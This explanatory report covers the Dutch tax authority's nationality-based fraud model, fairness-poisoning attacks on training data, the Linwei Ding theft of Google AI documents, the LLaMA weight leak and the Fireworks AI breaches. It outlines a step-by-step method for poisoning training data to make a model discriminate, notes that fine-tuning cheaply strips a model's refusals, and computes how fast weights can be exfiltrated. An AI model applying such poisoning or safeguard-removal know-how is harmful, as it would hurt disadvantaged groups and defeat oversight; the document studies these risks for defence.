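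From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not being Dutch could raise an applicant's score when combined with other indicators. The model treated applicants with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

To test for discrimination, the regulator asked whether the applicants were in comparable situations, whether the tax authority distinguished between them, whether this put some at a disadvantage, and whether the distinction lacked a reasonable and objective justification. Many foreigners qualify for the benefit, including EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. This weakens the argument the tax authority could have made, that foreigners do not always qualify. An indicator that combined nationality with residence status would have been a better guide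 to eligibility and relied less on nationality.

The model sent 100 applications a month to staff, or about 3,100 in total while it used the indicator. Between 543,000 and 634,000 households received the benefit each year in that period, so the model's direct reach was small. The regulator estimated that the violations affected hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly more than a million, but that estimate also covers two other practices. The tax authority kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file without needing it, and it used nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2014, for example, it searched for every applicant with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,074.

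In the wider childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some repay tens of thousands of euros. The regulator concluded that the use of nationality put people at greater risk of this treatment, but it did not attribute particular repayments to the model.

In July 2017 the tax authority's director-general also told the regulator that the authority did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, although its model did. The benefits department corrected the statement in April 2019.

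### What the fines were for

The regulator based both fines mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and on the Dutch law that preceded it. The 2021 fine consists of €750,000 for storing second nationalities, €1 million for the indicator in the model and €1 million for the fraud searches. The regulator raised the last two amounts above the usual maximum of €750,000 because the indicator and the searches were discriminatory.

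The 2022 fine has six parts:

| Violation | Fine | What the regulator found |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | €1,000,000 | No law was precise enough to permit such a large and intrusive collection |
| No clear purpose | €750,000 | The tax authority had never defined what the list was for, and departments used it differently |
| Inaccurate data | €750,000 | Staff recorded fraud without proof and left disproved suspicions in place |
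| Data kept too long | €250,000 | Entries went back to 2000, although the tax authority gave the limit as seven years |
| Weak security | €500,000 | Too many staff had access, and the logs were inadequate and unchecked |
| Privacy officer consulted too late | €450,000 | The officer first saw the privacy assessment a year after staff had completed it |

The regulator would have fined the tax authority €750,000 for keeping data too long, but took off €500,000 because this violation overlapped with the lack of a legal basis. None of the six parts of the fine is for discrimination as such, though the regulator took discrimination into account when judging how serious the violations were.

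The delay in consulting the privacy officer probably prolonged the harm. By January 2019 the tax authority had concluded in its own assessment that the list broke the law and needed replacing. The officer received the assessment in February 2020, after journalists had started asking questions, and within a week advised the tax authority to stop using the data. The list went offline the next day.

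### Compensation and reform

By April 2022 the tax authority had written to about 200,000 people to tell them they had been on the list, and about 100,000 of them had learned why. The tax authority did not always know the reason itself, and promised to tell people when it did not. The minister was also preparing a compensation scheme for people who had suffered unjustified consequences, without waiting for the studies of those consequences.

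The regulator has kept the tax authority under intensified supervision. In August 2025 it asked the authority for a plan to test the tools that select people for checks, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), a finance ministry memo. The tests were to cover several rules, including Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. One requirement, that serious consequences follow only after meaningful human review, would have stopped the automatic refusals of payment plans. It would not have prevented the discrimination in the childcare model, because a human did review each selected application and the discrimination lay in who got selected. To address that, the tax authority must meet a separate requirement to justify any distinction its tools make between people.

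Reform was still under way in 2026. On 24 March the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent the state secretary for finance a letter reassessing how the tax authority organises its protection of personal data (*Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

### How much was a failure of access control

Most of the discrimination came from choices that the tax authority had authorised. Perfect passwords and complete logs would not have removed the nationality indicator from the model or stopped officials from looking for surnames ending in "-ić", and the officials who refused payment plans were doing their jobs. Weak access control did expose sensitive data to thousands of employees who did not need it, and it probably spread the stigma of being on the list.

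Broader failures of data governance did more damage. If staff had recorded the results of their investigations, a cleared suspicion could not have counted against anyone years later.

Automated selection rules supplied many of the entries on the list, which was not itself AI, and three models for finding risky VAT returns treated being on it as a warning sign. Ministers told parliament that the tax authority had also used the list in 2013 for the "initial filling" of the benefits risk model. If this means that the model learned from the entries, every unfounded fraud tick among them was a false label in its training data.

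An outsider could add a false entry by sending a tip, without breaking in. The list held 46,734 entries that came from tips. This made it as exposed to false entries as training data collected from the open web.

### Measuring unfairness

To see what deliberate tampering could add, it helps to have a number for unfairness. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, use the disparate impact ratio:

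disparate impact ratio = share of the disadvantaged group that gets the good outcome ÷ share of the other group that gets it

A ratio of 1 means both groups get the good outcome equally often. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

Suppose that a model checks 10,000 benefit applications, 9,000 from a majority and 1,000 from a minority, and that 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. The good outcome is for the model to clear an application without a manual check. Someone then tampers with the training data so that the model stops 200 more correct applications from the minority. These numbers are invented:

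| | Before tampering | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applications cleared | 8,100 of 9,000 (90%) | 8,100 of 9,000 (90%) |
| Minority applications cleared | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Disparate impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Correct minority applications stopped | 20 of 900 | 220 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions in both groups | 440 | 640 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.6% | 93.6% |

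A correct application from the minority is now 11 times as likely to be stopped, but overall accuracy has fallen by only two points because the minority is a tenth of the total. An attacker could hide even this drop by also making the model clear 200 correct majority applications that it used to stop. Accuracy would then return to exactly 95.6%, and the ratio would fall to 0.76.

The ratio can miss discrimination when the bad outcome is rare. If the Dutch model had scored 50,000 applications in a month, 5,000 of them from people without Dutch nationality, and all 100 it selected for a check had come from those 5,000, it would have cleared 98% of the foreigners and 100% of the Dutch applicants. The ratio would be 0.98, well within the four-fifths rule, even though only foreigners were checked. Comparing how often each group was selected would reveal the problem, because the rates would be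 2% for foreigners and 0% for Dutch applicants.

### Making a model unfair on purpose

Solans and colleagues built an attack that adds false records to the training data in order to lower the ratio. It creates each record as follows:

1. Take a real record and reverse its label, for example from "low risk" to "high risk".
2. Train a model on the data with this record included.
3. Test the model on clean data to see how far it favours one group over the other.
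4. Change the record's other values slightly in the direction that increases the unfairness, but keep each value within the range found in the real data.
5. Repeat until further changes make no difference, then start on the next record.

The false records slightly shift the model's boundary between good and bad outcomes, so it rejects more people from the disadvantaged group and accepts more from the other.

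The team tested the attack on 2,000 artificial records and on a widely used set of more than 6,000 real ones, which is used to train models to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The attack worked even when the attacker did not know everything about the model and its data, but had only similar data and had to practise on a substitute model. The attacker had to alter only a limited number of records, and overall accuracy changed little.

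Mehrabi and colleagues, in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), tested two further methods on several real datasets. The "influence attack" also adjusts false records step by step. It severely damages fairness and lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to sacrifice, but it can be slow. The "anchoring attack" places false records close to selected real ones. It is subtler but gives the attacker less control over the loss of accuracy. The researchers left open whether existing defences, designed for attacks on accuracy, would stop either method. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) brings attacks on accuracy and on fairness into a single framework.

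These are demonstrations, and Solans and colleagues put few limits on the false records. Each value had to be plausible on its own, but the combination might describe a person who could not exist, and a simple consistency check might catch such a record.

Solans and colleagues point out that honest mistakes can have the same effect as an attack, for instance when people labelling photographs make more errors with one skin colour. The Dutch fraud ticks could have had this effect. If selection rules singled out one group more than others and staff ticked "fraud" for everyone selected, a model trained on those entries would associate the group with fraud without anyone intending it.

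Deliberate poisoning would have been harder to correct than what the tax authority did. The nationality indicator was a named item in the model, so the tax authority could find it, and removed it in October 2018. A model trained on poisoned labels may not need such an item, because it can identify a group from other details, much as officials did from surnames and gifts to mosques. The tax authority would have had to find the false entries before retraining the model, and its logs did not show which entries anyone had changed.

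## A Google engineer copies AI trade secrets

A company that opens its designs to most of its staff puts itself at risk. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal documents, many of them about the company's AI supercomputers, while he looked for work in China and then founded a start-up there. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers agreed that he had taken notes at work but argued that Google had guarded the documents too carelessly for the law to treat them as secrets.

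### What Ding took

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that work on the same task and constantly exchange results. Google designs some of these chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and also buys graphics processors. It hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that makes the graphics processors run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a revised list of the charges, this job entitled him to read confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software.

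From spring 2022 to spring 2023, Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives both numbers). Prosecutors identified 105 of these documents, more than 2,000 pages, as trade secrets. Those documents covered the design of the TPU chips and the systems built around them, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

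Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights, which would have given him a finished model. Someone with Ding's documents would still have to manufacture the chips, build the machines, write the software and train a model.

According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Google had software that was supposed to flag confidential material, but it relied on details such as a document's author and original folder, which the new notes did not carry.

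Ding's lawyers said the notes were meant to help him remember his work, but the timing suggests he had other uses in mind. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022, the same month he first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that offered him the job of chief technology officer in June. That August, the chairman asked him to tell colleagues about Google's internal website and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the rules covered the documents, "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. This is roughly the law, since engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but Ding still worked at Google and also had the documents.

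### How Google found out

Google's systems recorded the uploads, but nobody acted on them. The company logs about six million uploads and downloads a day, so the 129 files Ding uploaded that day were about one in every 46,500 transfers.

Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023, and by the end of May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for running large groups of AI chips. On 24 November he presented the company to investors in Beijing, at an event held by the start-up programme MiraclePlus. He claimed on one slide that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build a computing platform of this size, and that he was one of them. Five days later, while Google was still unaware that Zhisuan existed, he sent colleagues a company document that said they "just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

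On 2 December Ding uploaded 66 more files from China, and this time Google noticed. Some contained information about employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to take colleagues with him to a new job. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. After Ding said that he was not leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's confidential information, the investigator closed the case.

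The interview was probably Google's best chance to limit the damage. The logs already contained a year of earlier uploads, which investigators found quickly when they searched three weeks later. In the meantime, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the interview.

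In the last days of December, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour and locked his laptop the next morning, but by then he had deleted thousands of files from it. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google missed the main theft for 19 months and discovered it because of a tip. Google itself detected only the theft of the last 66 files, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits it with detecting the theft. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats was "horrific".

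### Whether Google had kept its secrets

US law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and it has economic value because it is secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). An organisation that neglects access control can therefore lose both its documents and their legal protection.

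The measures have to be reasonable, not perfect. A successful theft does not by itself prove that the owner was careless, because then nobody could ever be guilty of stealing a trade secret. The jury had to judge Google's effort as a whole, and Ding's success was only part of the evidence.

In the indictment, prosecutors listed the safeguards that they considered reasonable. Several of them worked badly in this case:

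| Safeguard, according to prosecutors | What happened with Ding |
|---|---|
| Software that monitors data leaving the network | Missed the uploads of 2022 and 2023, but Google caught 66 files in December 2023 |
| Logs of employees' file transfers | Recorded the uploads, but nobody investigated them until the tip |
| An alert when an employee's badge and login are in different places | A former intern scanned his badge on three days while he was in China, and Google did not flag it |
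| Access to the trade secrets only for staff whose work relates to them | Disputed, though Google did refuse him some documents in his last days there |
| Confidentiality agreement, code of conduct and training | Ding signed the agreement and the code, and copied the documents anyway |

The former intern testified that after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023, it was not unusual for people to scan badges for one another. The attendance rule had given employees a reason to falsify a record that the security team relied on, so an otherwise sound control failed.

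The defence concentrated on who could read the documents. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors had access to many of the 105, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, because 160,000 people cannot all have had jobs related to the design of AI chips. But the defence said "many", not "all", so both sides could be right about different documents.

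The defence also attacked Google's confidentiality labels. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, while one marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes the defence lawyer Grant Fondo telling the jury, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Missing labels leave honest employees unsure what they may share, and people learn to ignore labels if they see them on material that plainly isn't confidential.

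Finally, the defence said that Google had already published some of the information in patents, and published information is not secret. But patents often leave out details an engineer needs to build the invention, and the indictment refers to "implementation level details" of the chips, so the patents may have disclosed only part of the alleged trade secrets.

### What the jury and the judge decided

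The jury took about three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage, but the jurors also had to mark which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. In a later motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), his lawyers wrote that the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged secrets not proved. The lawyers could not easily have misstated the jury's findings, because the judge had the verdict form. It is unclear why they counted 112 secrets when prosecutors spoke of 105 documents.

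That leaves 15 proven secrets. Each theft count covered one of seven categories of secret, so proving one secret in each category would presumably have been enough to convict. For those 15, the jury must have accepted that Google took reasonable measures. Nobody has explained why the other 97 failed. The jurors may have thought them too widely available, already public or worthless, or prosecutors may not have shown enough about each one. The 15 may have been among the better protected secrets, so the verdict does not establish that a document open to 160,000 people is still a trade secret.

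The judge, Vince Chhabria, refused on 29 June to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial on them. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he "surreptitiously uploaded" the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). That answers the defence's claim about Ding's intentions, but not its criticism of Google. By letting the convictions stand, Chhabria accepted that a reasonable jury could find Google's safeguards adequate, but not necessarily that they were good.

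### Whether a rival could have copied the system

Government experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars developing. Steve Novak, the defence's expert, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or parts of it. He also thought they had minimal value to competitors (Eslinger, 2026, *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*).

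The experts were partly answering different questions. A document can save a rival months of trial and error without containing enough to rebuild the whole system. The law requires only that the information have value because it is secret, so prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone could copy the system. The conviction could therefore be sound even if Novak was right about replication. His opinion that the documents had little value to competitors is more relevant to the legal test, and the jury evidently disagreed with it for at least 15 secrets.

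Some evidence from China supports Novak on the practical question. After an interview in which Ding's experience had seemed promising, a recruiter passed on the company's worry that Google engineers may not adapt well elsewhere, because Google builds most of its own infrastructure and integrates it so tightly. Documents that describe one part of such a system may also be hard to use elsewhere. In 2023 the investment firm Sinovation Ventures rejected the Rongshu project because its plans gave too little technical detail.

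Ding's contrary claims to investors are poor evidence of what he could build. Prosecutors say he invented a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met, using an email account in the man's name, so he may well have exaggerated his abilities too.

No product based on the documents is known, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the alleged secrets to anyone. Bloomberg Government reported that Fondo made the same point in his closing argument and added that Ding had neither used the documents nor tried to sell them. However, in August 2023 Ding uploaded a video of a product demonstration from his work computer and gave MiraclePlus a link to it. According to prosecutors, the video showed him explaining technology that Google had built. Google clearly lost confidentiality, but it is much less certain that it lost any business.

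### The espionage acquittal, the sentence and the appeals

Theft of trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that intent or knowledge.

Much of his reasoning concerned dates. Ding had finished uploading the secrets by spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came mainly from the autumn. That evidence included plans to serve government-controlled customers and an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. At a hearing in June, Courthouse News reported, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer an intention in April from what Ding did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed to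 the download in December, but Chhabria told them they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that even the later evidence "merely suggested" a wish to make money from the Chinese government.

The theft convictions stood, although Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If he is right, Google's failure to notice it looks worse.

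Before sentencing, the defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. The maximum prison sentence was ten years for each theft count.

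Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports it as $25,000. One figure probably has a misplaced zero. The lower figure is somewhat more likely because Miller was writing for a specialist legal news service within hours of the hearing.

By October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department was appealing the espionage acquittal. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). This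 finding came from the government, not a court, and does not show that Zhisuan built anything from the documents. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### The case for open access, and its price

A company may have good reasons to let most of its engineers read most of its technical documents. The chips, network and software of an AI supercomputer depend on one another. If a training run is slow, a programmer who can look up how the network card handles traffic may find the cause in an hour instead of waiting days for permission. Shared documents also help teams avoid solving the same problem twice. Strict limits create a security risk of their own, because people who cannot get a file officially may ask a colleague to send it, and then nobody knows who has a copy.

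The risk grows with the number of readers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one employee in 50,000 would steal a particular document in any given year:

160,000 readers ÷ 50,000 = 3.2 expected thefts a year

500 readers ÷ 50,000 = 0.01 expected thefts a year, or one in a century

A smaller group also gives investigators fewer suspects. But limiting access to 500 specialists does not stop a thief who is among them, and Ding may have been. According to prosecutors, his job entitled him to read about the data centres' hardware and software. Least privilege might have kept some of the chip designs from him, but probably not the documents closest to his work.

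A company can keep some of the benefit if, for example, everyone can read a general description of how a chip works but only the people who build or program it can open the detailed specifications. Others could ask for access, and the company would record who asked and why.

A company also has to watch what people do with documents they are allowed to read. Software that compares outgoing text with the text of secret documents would have been more likely to catch Ding than software that looked for authors and folders, though his files included 4,374 screenshots, which are harder to compare. It would have been simpler to count outgoing files, because a security team should question an engineer who sends 129 files to a personal account in one day, whatever the files contain.

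## Model weights in the wrong hands: LLaMA in 2023 and Fireworks AI in 2026

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model, which Ding's documents could not provide. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it. In October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, accessed incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers.

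### What the file allows

A paying user of a chatbot sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can record the exchange, block a request, close the account or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to somebody who runs the weights on their own machines, because it never sees their requests and can't switch off their copy.

Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model by fine-tuning it. By Meta's count, training the largest LLaMA took about a million hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $2 million at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that because it starts from the trained model.

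Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a chatbot's refusals come from training that anyone holding the weights can reverse. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports removing the safeguards from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200, while the model kept its general abilities. Some companies also let paying users fine-tune models, but they run the training on their own machines, where they can inspect the training examples and refuse the job.

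A company can also cancel a stolen password in seconds, but it has no way to revoke a copy of a model's weights, and a court order only helps with copies that somebody can find. However, whoever holds the copy has to supply the processors to run it and doesn't get the developer's later improvements.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of the file determines how quickly a thief can get it out. LLaMA's largest version has 65 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes:

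65 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 130 billion bytes, or 130 GB

A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices have, carries 0.125 GB per second:

130 GB ÷ 0.125 GB per second = 1,040 seconds, or about 17 minutes

If the owner lets only 1 GB a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the same theft takes 130 days. A thief can shorten that time by rounding each parameter to half a byte before sending the file, though the model loses some accuracy.

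| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 130 days |
| 65 billion parameters, half a byte each | 32.5 GB | 4 minutes | 33 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 5.5 years |

The limit interferes little with legitimate use, because a model's answers are much smaller than the model itself. A page of text is about 4,000 bytes, so 1 GB a day leaves room for 250,000 one-page answers. A popular chatbot needs more than that, but raising the limit also helps thieves. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security around its most capable model at the time.

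Limiting how much data can leave a network each day slows a theft, but this helps only if the owner discovers the theft before it is complete. At 1 GB a day, a thief could have copied the largest version of LLaMA in just over four months, and Google took 19 months to discover Ding's main theft. A network limit also doesn't stop someone who can plug a drive into the right machine. The protection needed depends on the likely thief, so the research institute RAND grades its security levels for weights by the attackers they should stop.

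### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size, and that it could run on a single graphics processor. Until then, most people could use a language model of this quality only through a company's website or programming interface.

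Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access to LLaMA, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Each of them then downloaded the complete weights, and nothing in the files enforced the licence.

On 3 March somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was to a torrent, in which everyone who downloads the files also passes pieces of them to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. The download was listed at 219 GB, the expected size of all four models. Together they have about 117 billion parameters, which take up 235 billion bytes, and many programs count a gigabyte as slightly more than a billion bytes. Another user proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

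Anyone approved for access, or anyone with access to an approved person's copy, could leak the weights without a break-in. Meta has not publicly named anyone as the source. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them. The requests made the weights slightly harder to find but could not remove copies that people already had.

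In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before the release, and warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. As an example, they said LLaMA had written a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

The difference arose because LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything, not because it leaked. The researchers Meta approved had received it in the same condition. The example is also mild, because a fraudster can write such a note without help. A model would be more useful for writing thousands of them, each adapted to its victim.

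### What people did with it

Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It used the rounding trick from the table above, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter version to about 3.5 GB. The software came without weights, so users had to find those themselves. A few days later, a group at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the same model fine-tuned for under $600 to follow instructions. In May, another programmer, Eric Hartford, deleted the refusals from a set of training examples and used the rest to make an "uncensored" model based on LLaMA.

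Much of this was useful. Students and small companies could study the internals of a capable model and keep private documents on their own machines. Some of the people building on LLaMA had Meta's approval, so not all of this work depended on the leak.

Reporters have documented much less misuse than the senators feared. The Washington Post described a sexually explicit chatbot built on LLaMA in June 2023. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called this unauthorised, but by then anyone could download such a model legally, so the case provides little evidence about the effects of the leak. No large fraud or cyberattack is publicly known to have depended on the leaked files. This is less reassuring than it would be for a chatbot run by a company, because nobody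 records what people do with a model at home, and a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it.

Meta soon made the leak nearly irrelevant. On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, it released Llama 2, a better model, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses, with an exception mainly for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. In July 2024 it released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Meta lost control over who had LLaMA, but probably lost little money because it had not been selling the model.

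### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). It mostly runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Customers can also upload their own data and have Fireworks adapt a model to it, so it holds a lot that belongs to other companies.

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the two bulletins the company published afterwards. In the October bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had reached settings used in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored passwords and keys to other services in those settings. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models,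 datasets, training data or live requests.

The company corrected this on 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. According to the bulletin quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the billing information included addresses, invoices and account balances but no card numbers, which Fireworks does not store.

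By then there had been another intrusion. On 23 October, attackers compromised a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder used that access to get into the machines and run programs, which exposed more customer data. An unnamed source told Claims Journal that tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data.

David and Claims Journal both connect the datasets and incomplete weights with the misuse of credentials that Fireworks found on 6 October. If they are right, the intruder may already have reached this material when Fireworks said in its October notice that it had no evidence of that. Fireworks's statement stood for a month. McKinsey also reported "no evidence" in its finding about Lilli. A customer who reads those words a few days after a break-in should assume that the investigation has barely started.

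Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials, but its repairs give some idea of what was wrong. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the company removed excess privileges, closed network routes, restricted access to storage and improved its logs. It also switched off the function that let customers upload and download training datasets themselves. The excess privileges show that Fireworks had not been following the principle of least privilege, though few companies follow it completely.

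### What incomplete weights are worth

The bulletin's phrase "incomplete models" could mean models still in training or files with parts missing. The difference matters to the customers because a model taken during training may still work, only less well than the finished version. If parts of the file were missing, a model built from scratch would probably be useless.

If the stolen model was adapted from an open one, however, the thief can download the original to fill the gaps. Companies often store such an adaptation as a small separate file that lists only the changes. Someone who has that file and the public model has the complete adapted model. Nobody has reported which kind of model the intruder reached at Fireworks, or that anyone has used or sold the weights.

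The datasets may be a greater loss than the weights. A company that fine-tunes an open model adds little to its general ability. Its contribution comes from its own data, such as support conversations or examples of good work, and a rival with that data could train a newer model on it a year later.

### Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three Fireworks customers reported losses of their own. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all of them.

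Uber had set up cloud storage for Fireworks. On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to open it and took names, addresses, dates of birth, and the numbers and photographs of driving licences. The breach affected 149,346 people, according to notices to US state authorities cited in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials the day before. 林 says Fireworks began to notify customers on 7 October, but Uber heard only on 9 October and cut the connection at once. Uber's investigators established on 13 October that the intruder had used the credentials to reach the company's data (Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026)). Uber monitored the storage area, but the alerts never went off because the credentials were valid and the intruder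 looked like the supplier. By mid-November Uber had found no misuse of the data and was offering drivers free credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, learned of its loss in stages, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that customer data might be involved after all. The final set of data, which Notion received two days later, contained transcripts of people's chats with Notion's AI.

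Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most transcripts carried no label showing who had written them or where. The lack of labels protects only people who did not mention their own names, employers or projects. Notion advised customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

Fireworks had a policy of not keeping requests and answers from its live service, and 杨 reports that the company found no evidence of a leak there. The policy did not cover Notion's transcripts, because Notion had sent them for a separate job, sorting chats by subject to show customers how they used AI.

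The case of Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code with AI, went furthest. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company describes these steps:

1. Cursor gives Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of its coding assistant's work, which Cursor may use for training.
2. An attacker obtains the key through Fireworks and copies the records. The key allows reading only.
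3. A few of the records contain credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker uses them to enter other services that Cursor's staff rely on, and finds more credentials there.
4. On 29 October the attacker uses one of these to replace a popular add-on, Anthropic's Claude Code, with a malicious copy in Cursor's online store.

The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor says the attacker never reached the system the company uses to ship its own program, and that the company blocked the last activity it saw, on 1 November.

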